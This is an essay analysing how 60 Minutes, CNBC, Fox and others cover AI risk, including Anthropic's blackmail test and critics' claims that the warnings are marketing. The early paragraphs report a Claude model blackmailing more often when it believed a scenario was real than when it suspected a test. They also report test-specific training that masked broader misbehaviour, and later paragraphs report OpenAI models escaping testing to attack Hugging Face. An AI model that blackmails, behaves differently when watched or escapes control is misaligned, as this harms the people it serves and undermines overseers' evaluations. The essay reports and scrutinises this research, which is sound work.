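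CBS reported that Anthropic had made changes and found no blackmail when it tested Claude again. In the study, however, the researchers had asked Claude to judge whether the situation was real. Claude blackmailed 55.1% of the time when it concluded that it was real, compared with 6.5% when it thought it was in a test. A newer model might therefore pass because it behaves better, or because it has become better at recognising the test, which had been in the news for months.

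*Teaching Claude why*, which Anthropic published in May 2026, adds another reason for caution. It reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on this evaluation, but also that training a model on situations very similar to the test can reduce blackmail without improving its conduct in a broader set of tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate close to zero this way, but it still misbehaved much more often in unfamiliar situations than Opus 4.5 and later models did.

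CBS's explanation of the blackmail was confusing. It said that Claude "has no thoughts or feelings", then reported that Joshua Batson's team at Anthropic had found patterns of activity inside the model that they identified as panic. Both statements can be true, since a model can represent panic without feeling it, much as a calm novelist can write a terrified character. Viewers needed that explanation, as well as an account of how researchers identify such patterns.

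Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), which Batson co-wrote, describes one method. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, fed the stories back into the model and recorded which internal patterns went with which emotion. They then ran a similar blackmail test on an early version of the model, which blackmailed in 22% of cases. Artificially strengthening the pattern for "desperate" raised that rate, and strengthening "calm" lowered it, so the patterns influence what the model does. Anthropic says this doesn't show whether a model feels anything, so CBS had less reason to be sure that it doesn't.

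CBS used human terms even more freely in a companion piece, *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*. In a simulation, a version of Claude that was running a vending-machine business closed it but kept being charged a $2 fee. CBS wrote that Claude "panicked" and drafted an email to the FBI. Logan Graham, who leads the team that stress-tests Claude, told Cooper that Claude had a sense of moral responsibility. Yet the same piece makes the AI look far from all-powerful, reporting that it lost money, that an employee tricked it out of $200, and that it told a customer to look for it in a blue blazer.

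Critics can also point to Anthropic's purpose in running the blackmail test. Willison (2026) quotes a member of the company's alignment team, who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people". *60 Minutes* broadcast a demonstration that Anthropic had designed to be retold. That doesn't make the result false, and Anthropic released its methods so that other researchers could check it, but the show's producers had good reason to ask one of those researchers to appear.

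### Whether the warnings are marketing

CNN (2025) had made this charge in its business newsletter six months before Cooper's report. Amodei had just predicted huge losses of office jobs, days after Anthropic released a new version of Claude. CNN argued that he had pitched the warning to draw attention to the company's work.

Cooper told Amodei that some people call Anthropic's approach safety theatre that is good for business. Amodei replied that people can already verify some of what he says, that the rest depends on the future, and that "we're not always gonna be right, but we're calling it as best we can". His reply addresses whether the warnings are accurate and honest, but not whether they help Anthropic sell its products, which they could do even if every word were true. Cooper also asked who had elected Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman to make such decisions, and Amodei said "no one"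 (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). Cooper's questions were good, but each exchange ended with Amodei's answer.

Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025) makes the more specific accusation that the regulation Amodei wants would suit rich companies and keep out newcomers that can't afford to comply. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said something similar that month about Anthropic's report of an AI-run cyberattack. He thought the report would scare legislators into restricting models that anyone can download. Economists call this regulatory capture, but whether it applies depends on the rules. Two months before the interview, Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which places its heaviest duties on AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and so costs small rivals very little.

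Cal Newport argued at length in a June 2026 interview with Amanpour and Company, on public television, that AI companies engage in "doom trolling", which means telling their own customers that the products may cause devastation. He suggests that the companies have commercial motives, because such talk makes the technology seem so important that people care less about a company's present revenue, attracts engineers in San Francisco who already think this way, and may bring about regulation that holds back competitors. His best example is Anthropic's Mythos model, which he says the company described to reporters and the White House as too dangerous to release, then released about six weeks later with fairly standard safeguards.

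But Newport thinks money explains less than the culture of Silicon Valley, where the idea that machines may replace humanity has become so normal that people no longer notice how it sounds to everyone else. In September, after Coxon resigned, Newport guessed in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that AI leaders in some sense see themselves as prophets, which implies that they mean what they say. If Newport is right, television's mistake was to present an ideology as expert knowledge, not to air free advertisements.

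Some of Newport's own evidence also counts against the marketing theory. He says that in the spring of 2026, around the time Anthropic and OpenAI began talking to bankers about selling shares to the public, AI executives backed away from their predictions of mass white-collar unemployment. If frightening people reliably made a company more valuable, they would have had reason to continue, although Newport adds that they then turned to warnings about superintelligence. Hari Sreenivasan, who interviewed him, said the US government had responded to the talk of danger by barring foreign nationals from using Anthropic's model, which a company interested only in sales would not have wanted.

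Defenders of the warnings often cite Coxon, who gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving before they vested. Axios adds that he had worked there for only four months and still owns equity in OpenAI. He could therefore gain if investors think AI is powerful, but he was also calling on OpenAI to slow down, which could cost him money if it did. Either way, his resignation is weak evidence about the sincerity of executives such as Amodei, who still have large stakes in their companies.

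### Who supplies the news

In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Rasmus Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute at Oxford, collected research on how far the industry leads AI coverage in general. He cites a 2018 study in which J. Scott Brennen and colleagues examined British news articles about AI. Nearly 60% of the articles were tied to industry products, initiatives or announcements, and a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Researchers in Canada found that the press there treated AI more as business news than as science and quoted very few critics. A review of 30 studies from various countries found mostly positive coverage with an economic slant.

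None of the studies that Nielsen cites is about television, and most predate ChatGPT. They also measure something slightly different from what critics of *60 Minutes* complain about. The older coverage relied on companies for good news, whereas Amodei gave CBS bad news, and his interview would be classed as critical of AI in a count of positive and negative stories. A better measure for television would be to list everyone who speaks in each segment on AI and their employers. All six speakers in Pelley's report on Google worked for a single company, but critics picked that segment because it was so one-sided, so it doesn't show what is typical.

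## The view that television made AI risk a story about markets and politics

People who hold this view say that most AI airtime goes to share prices, jobs, competition with China and fights between the parties. Even when reporters check every company claim and interview plenty of independent experts, viewers can come away thinking that the main question about AI is whether to sell their Nvidia shares. Existential risk comes up mainly as a startling remark by an executive or a quarrel between two camps, and the programme moves on before anyone explains how the danger would arise.

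Defenders of the coverage reply that viewers can do something about their savings, their work and their vote, but very little about whether a laboratory keeps control of its models. They also point out that business presenters regularly question the people who run these laboratories, which few other journalists get to do.

### CNBC

This view is easiest to defend for CNBC, because its viewers watch it for market news. CNBC says its mission is to help business leaders, the financial community and "anyone with assets to ..." make informed decisions.

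CNBC divides its AI coverage largely by company. Kate Rooney, who had covered OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, switched to covering Microsoft in March 2026 but still reports on AI (Roush, 2026, *CNBC’s Rooney to cover Microsoft*). MacKenzie Sigalos covers Alphabet and Apple with a focus on AI (Roush, 2026, *CNBC taps Sigalos to cover Apple and Alphabet*). Ashley Capoot covers OpenAI and Anthropic for the website (Roush, 2025, *CNBC promotes Capoot to tech reporter*). Andrew Ross Sorkin, who also runs DealBook at The New York Times, co-hosts the morning programme *Squawk Box*.

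Deirdre Bosa, an anchor in San Francisco, left CNBC at the end of August to start a show about AI (Roush, 2026, *Bosa departing CNBC to start AI show*). Yahoo Finance will carry it live for an hour a day. *Deirdre Bosa partners with Yahoo Finance on new AI live show* (Axios, 2026) reports that the planned guests include researchers and policymakers, but that the show will also focus on markets, jobs and the economy, which matter most to Yahoo Finance's users.

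Beats like these suit shareholders, but no reporter has an obvious duty to ask whether people could switch off a very capable AI, because that question isn't about any one company, such as Microsoft or Apple. Usually a guest raises it.

Paul Tudor Jones, a billionaire hedge-fund manager, discussed AI risk on *Squawk Box* on 6 May 2025. He had just been to a technology conference where participants had to agree or disagree that there is a 10% chance that AI will kill half of humanity in the next 20 years. Axios' *Paul Tudor Jones issues warnings about AI, tariffs* (2025) reports Jones as saying that all four AI developers from an earlier panel argued in favour. It omits his statement that most of the room disagreed, which appears in the excerpts from an unofficial transcript in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Paul Tudor Jones To CNBC*. Their disagreement is ambiguous, because a person who disagreed could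 have thought the chance was 1% or 30%. The death of half of humanity would be the worst catastrophe in history, but it would not in itself be an existential catastrophe, because about four billion people would survive.

Jones said that he was no technology expert but had spent his life managing risk, and that he thought markets were "irrelevant" to this topic. "Because it's existential," Sorkin said, and Jones agreed. Sorkin says nothing else about the danger in the published excerpts, though he may have pressed harder elsewhere in the interview. There was plenty to ask, including who the four developers were and how they thought AI would kill billions of people. Axios found Jones vague about how this would happen, with references only to "biohacking" and "weapons".

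Jones called on President Trump to regulate AI, and compared the 30 months since large language models had reached the public with the 18 months it took to set up the Atomic Energy Commission after the Second World War. The interview also covered tariffs and interest rates, and Jones predicted that shares would fall to new lows. Axios opened its story with the trade war and the stock market, and put AI further down.

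Coverage of his later interviews was similar. In June 2025 Jones spoke to Bloomberg Television, and Bloomberg's *Paul Tudor Jones Fears AI Job Losses Will Worsen Social Division* (2025) focused on jobs and inequality. When Sorkin interviewed him again that October, Fortune (2025) reported his comparison of the stock market with the boom of 1999. Jones returned to *Squawk Box* on 7 May 2026 and called AI the greatest challenge humanity had ever faced, according to Aesop Academy (2026). The summary of Squawk Pod's *Paul Tudor Jones with an AI Outlook* (2026) begins with his market outlook and mentions the dangers of AI only after its opportunities and regulation. Jain's *Paul Tudor Jones Draws Apple II Parallel For ChatGPT, Claude Code* (2026) opens with a comparison between today's chatbots and the first personal computers.

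Jones also said in that interview that the AI boom in shares had another year or two to run and that he had been buying. Buying shares while fearing extinction isn't quite a contradiction, though Aesop Academy calls it one. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out, so an investor who fears extinction may as well buy shares that will do well if it doesn't happen. For the same reason, a rising share price is very weak evidence about how dangerous AI is, and a channel that judges news by its effect on prices will tend to miss this risk.

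In 2026, Jones specifically asked for a rule requiring watermarks on AI-generated content. Watermarks might help people spot a fake video, but they would do nothing to stop an AI from helping to build a biological weapon. An anchor could have asked him how the rule would address the danger.

Jones is only one guest, and any interviewer would ask a fund manager about funds. CNBC has also featured AI policy researchers. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, took part in a discussion at the channel's CEO Council Summit. CSET's *Two AI experts on the full spectrum surrounding the technology* (2026), listed on 8 June, describes its subject as AI's impact on society, from "extreme promise to intense fear". The setting counts in CNBC's favour, because chief executives have more say than most people over how companies use AI.

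Rooney offers another defence of business reporters. She told Barrett Media that she asks everyone she interviews "What's the risk?", because people in Silicon Valley don't think about it enough. It's a good habit, but she was talking partly about Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur whose exchange collapsed. The question is also so broad that an executive can answer it by talking about competition or next year's revenue.

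### Altman, Huang and the politicians

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke to Bloomberg Television in early September 2026, when Americans were increasingly unhappy about data centres, electricity bills and the threat to jobs. He attributed some of the unease to poor communication about AI's eventual benefits, saying, "The industry has done a terrible job of this on the whole" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*).

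Altman has a point if people haven't heard what AI could do for medicine, for example. His answer is much weaker for people who fear losing control of AI, since some of the most worrying news had come from his own company. The OpenAI models that escaped from testing that summer had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models, without their developers noticing. Within days of the interview, OpenAI's top scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that the world was not ready for a rapid rise in AI and said he expected developers to slow down voluntarily. Better advertising would not have answered either concern. A presenter who can get Altman into a studio is in an unusually good position to ask about both, so the defence of business television depends heavily on the follow-up questions.

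In CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026), Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, takes the opposite side from Coxon. He calls predictions that AI could destroy humanity within a few years irresponsible and unscientific. Nvidia profits from the AI boom, but that doesn't make him wrong. A more interesting problem is that he had just greeted OpenAI's Astra model by saying "AGI has arrived". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which The Philadelphia Inquirer explains as AI more capable than humans. If Huang believes AGI already exists, viewers need to know why he is confident that people will stay in control of it. Those who hear both men learn that they disagree, but not which step in the argument they disagree about.

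When reporters asked President Trump about AI safety that month, he turned to the race with China and said that "whoever wins with AI wins". Coverage that follows his lead will be about who is ahead. But political coverage can also include existential risk. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligent models, and in July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to support a way of deliberately pacing AI development. If only governments can make every company slow down at once, existential risk belongs in political coverage. The complaint is fair when a programme reports who attacked whom over the Sanders bill without explaining what the bill is meant to prevent.

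### Counting airtime

Few figures exist to check the claim that *most* AI airtime goes to markets and politics. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University made an early count in 2023. Columbia Journalism Review's *How the media is covering ChatGPT* reports that television began to air almost daily stories about chatbots early that year. CNBC mentioned ChatGPT more than any other channel, and the business channels as a group mentioned it more than the cable news channels. Among the latter, CNN and Fox News mentioned it more than MSNBC. The GDELT Project's *OpenAI Has Faded From Television News* (2024) reports that OpenAI had largely disappeared from television news, although it still led its field.

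Both counts rely on closed captions. The Internet Archive records the broadcasts and stores their captions with the time each line appeared. GDELT, a project that monitors news around the world, lets researchers search the captions. Its software divides the airtime into 15-second blocks and calculates the share that contain a given word.

Counting keywords is quick and covers far more television than anyone could watch, but it misses a great deal. A search for "extinction" would not find Hinton's remark to Pelley that AI systems "might take over". A search for "OpenAI" finds nothing when a presenter says "the company" or talks about Google's models, so the decline that GDELT found in April 2024 does not necessarily mean that coverage of AI fell, and CBS repeated the Hinton segment two months later. A count also gives a warning about human survival the same weight as a tip to buy Microsoft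 stock. CNBC's lead in 2023 therefore shows that ChatGPT came up most often there, but not what people said about it.

The people the Tow Center interviewed had almost the opposite complaint from the one about markets. Nick Diakopoulos, who studies computing and journalism at Northwestern University, spoke of a "Hollywood-ification" of the public's understanding of AI. The article expresses concern that science-fiction stories, including some that followed Hinton's warnings, shut the public out of discussions about ethics and the future of work. Jenna Burrell, of the research institute Data & Society, thought the press had lost sight of how much money and power AI was giving to a very small group, which suggests that extensive business coverage doesn't guarantee scrutiny of the businesses.

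Researchers can learn more from captions by looking at the words around each mention. University of Colorado Boulder's *'Selling anger'* describes how Diego Garcia, Ryan Lewis and Maximilian Rohrer did this for six channels between 2012 and 2024. They found the names of public figures, used Wikipedia to identify each person's party and other traits, and judged from the surrounding 150 words whether the coverage was positive or negative. People in politics made up about 60% of those named, and more than 75% in election years. CNBC and Bloomberg were less political, while Fox Business resembled Fox News.

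The study isn't about AI, and it measures the share of names rather than airtime. Its findings still make it seem more likely that a cable channel will turn AI into a partisan issue in a year like 2026, with congressional elections in November. A researcher could apply the same method to AI by taking every mention and checking whether the nearby words concern stocks, jobs, China or human survival. Nobody appears to have published such a count for 2025 or 2026.

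The nearest substitute, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), covers news outlets in general. It sorted the AI risks in coverage from six regions into categories. Existential threats were most prominent in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0%, and less prominent elsewhere, including North America. That fits the complaint that the subject is marginal. But the study doesn't measure television and came out well before the alarm of autumn 2026, so the complaint remains a reasonable guess about CNBC and is untested for the other channels.

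### Fox News

In *Woke AI is a big threat to free speech*, Hansen (2026) examined how Fox News has talked about AI risk since the release of ChatGPT. For this study, Hansen designed a form of discourse analysis, a close reading of how language presents a subject. Hansen concludes that Fox presents AI risk mainly as a danger from China, as an attempt by the left to impose its ideology, and as something for individuals to deal with themselves.

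Hansen calls the combination a "red-techno scare", a modern form of anti-communism, and argues that it affects which government responses seem legitimate. If the danger is China, the United States should build AI faster. If the danger is left-wing bias, companies should retrain their chatbots. If people have to protect themselves, the government doesn't need to do much. None of these views is a reason to delay the most capable systems.

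Several examples fit the first two patterns. The investor Kevin O'Leary alleged that the Chinese Communist Party was funding critics of the data centre he wanted to build in Utah. According to Folkenflik (2026), Fox apologised for the claims, O'Leary backed away from them, and some of the critics sued him and the network. In 2023 a Fox host called ChatGPT a "woke superweapon", according to Columbia Journalism Review. Dan Schneider of the Media Research Center, a conservative group that monitors the press, appeared on *Fox & Friends* on 30 December 2025. According to the group's own account (MRC Free Speech America, 2025), he dismissed predictions of mass layoffs and warned that AI systems were "excellent at censoring conservatives".

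The third pattern also appears outside Fox. On the *PBS News Hour* in April 2026, Bennett (2026) interviewed Josh Tyrangiel of The Atlantic about the threat to jobs. Tyrangiel advised people to work out how AI could make them faster and which tasks they would trust it with, rather than wait for regulation. This is the kind of practical help that defenders of the coverage have in mind. It is also individual responsibility in Hansen's sense, and although the advice is sensible for an accountant, it doesn't protect anyone against an AI that nobody can correct.

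Hansen acknowledges that the study starts from a view of what AI ought to do for society. That isn't a reason to reject it, but "mainly" is a claim about proportions, which a count would support better than a close reading. Fox has also covered extinction directly. Bret Baier interviewed Coxon in September 2026, and Coxon told him that countries have "no other choice but to cooperate internationally", according to The Daily Wire, which thought Coxon too junior to deserve the attention. Fox's audience thus heard a case for working with other countries, which is hard to reconcile with treating AI purely as a contest with China.

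Howard Kurtz, Fox's media analyst, had written about the subject on the network's website a year earlier. In *Apocalypse Now?*, Kurtz (2025) repeats an estimate by some industry leaders of a 25% chance that AI will wipe out humanity, and jokes that this leaves a 3 in 4 chance of living out our lives. He observes that society got over the loss of the horse-and-buggy trade to the car. The comparison is fair for jobs but not for extinction, because nobody would be left to recover. Kurtz takes the danger half seriously, and finds it strange that AI's creators didn't or couldn't build in safety measures. But his headline is about why the media are "suddenly freaking out", so even this piece is partly about the behaviour of the press rather than the risk.

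### The *60 Minutes* report on work

*60 Minutes* aired a segment on AI data centres on 20 September 2026 and one on employment on 4 October. CBS News' *Will AI take your job?* (2026) lasts 13 minutes 15 seconds and is about Americans who teach AI systems the skills and knowledge they built up over their careers.

Job loss is a good example for the defence. Forlini complained that Coxon left people with nothing to do, but viewers whose profession is next can learn to use the systems, charge a lot to train them or refuse to help. People can also already observe lost work, without accepting any theory about a superintelligence's goals.

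In the full title, CBS asks whether AI will take your job or "transform the way you work". Under either answer, people still run the economy and AI does what they ask. But a professional who teaches an AI system everything she knows also makes it more capable, and Hinton and Coxon fear what happens when such systems become more capable than the people in charge of them. A report on work could therefore lead naturally to the question of control, but CBS's title and summary mention only jobs.
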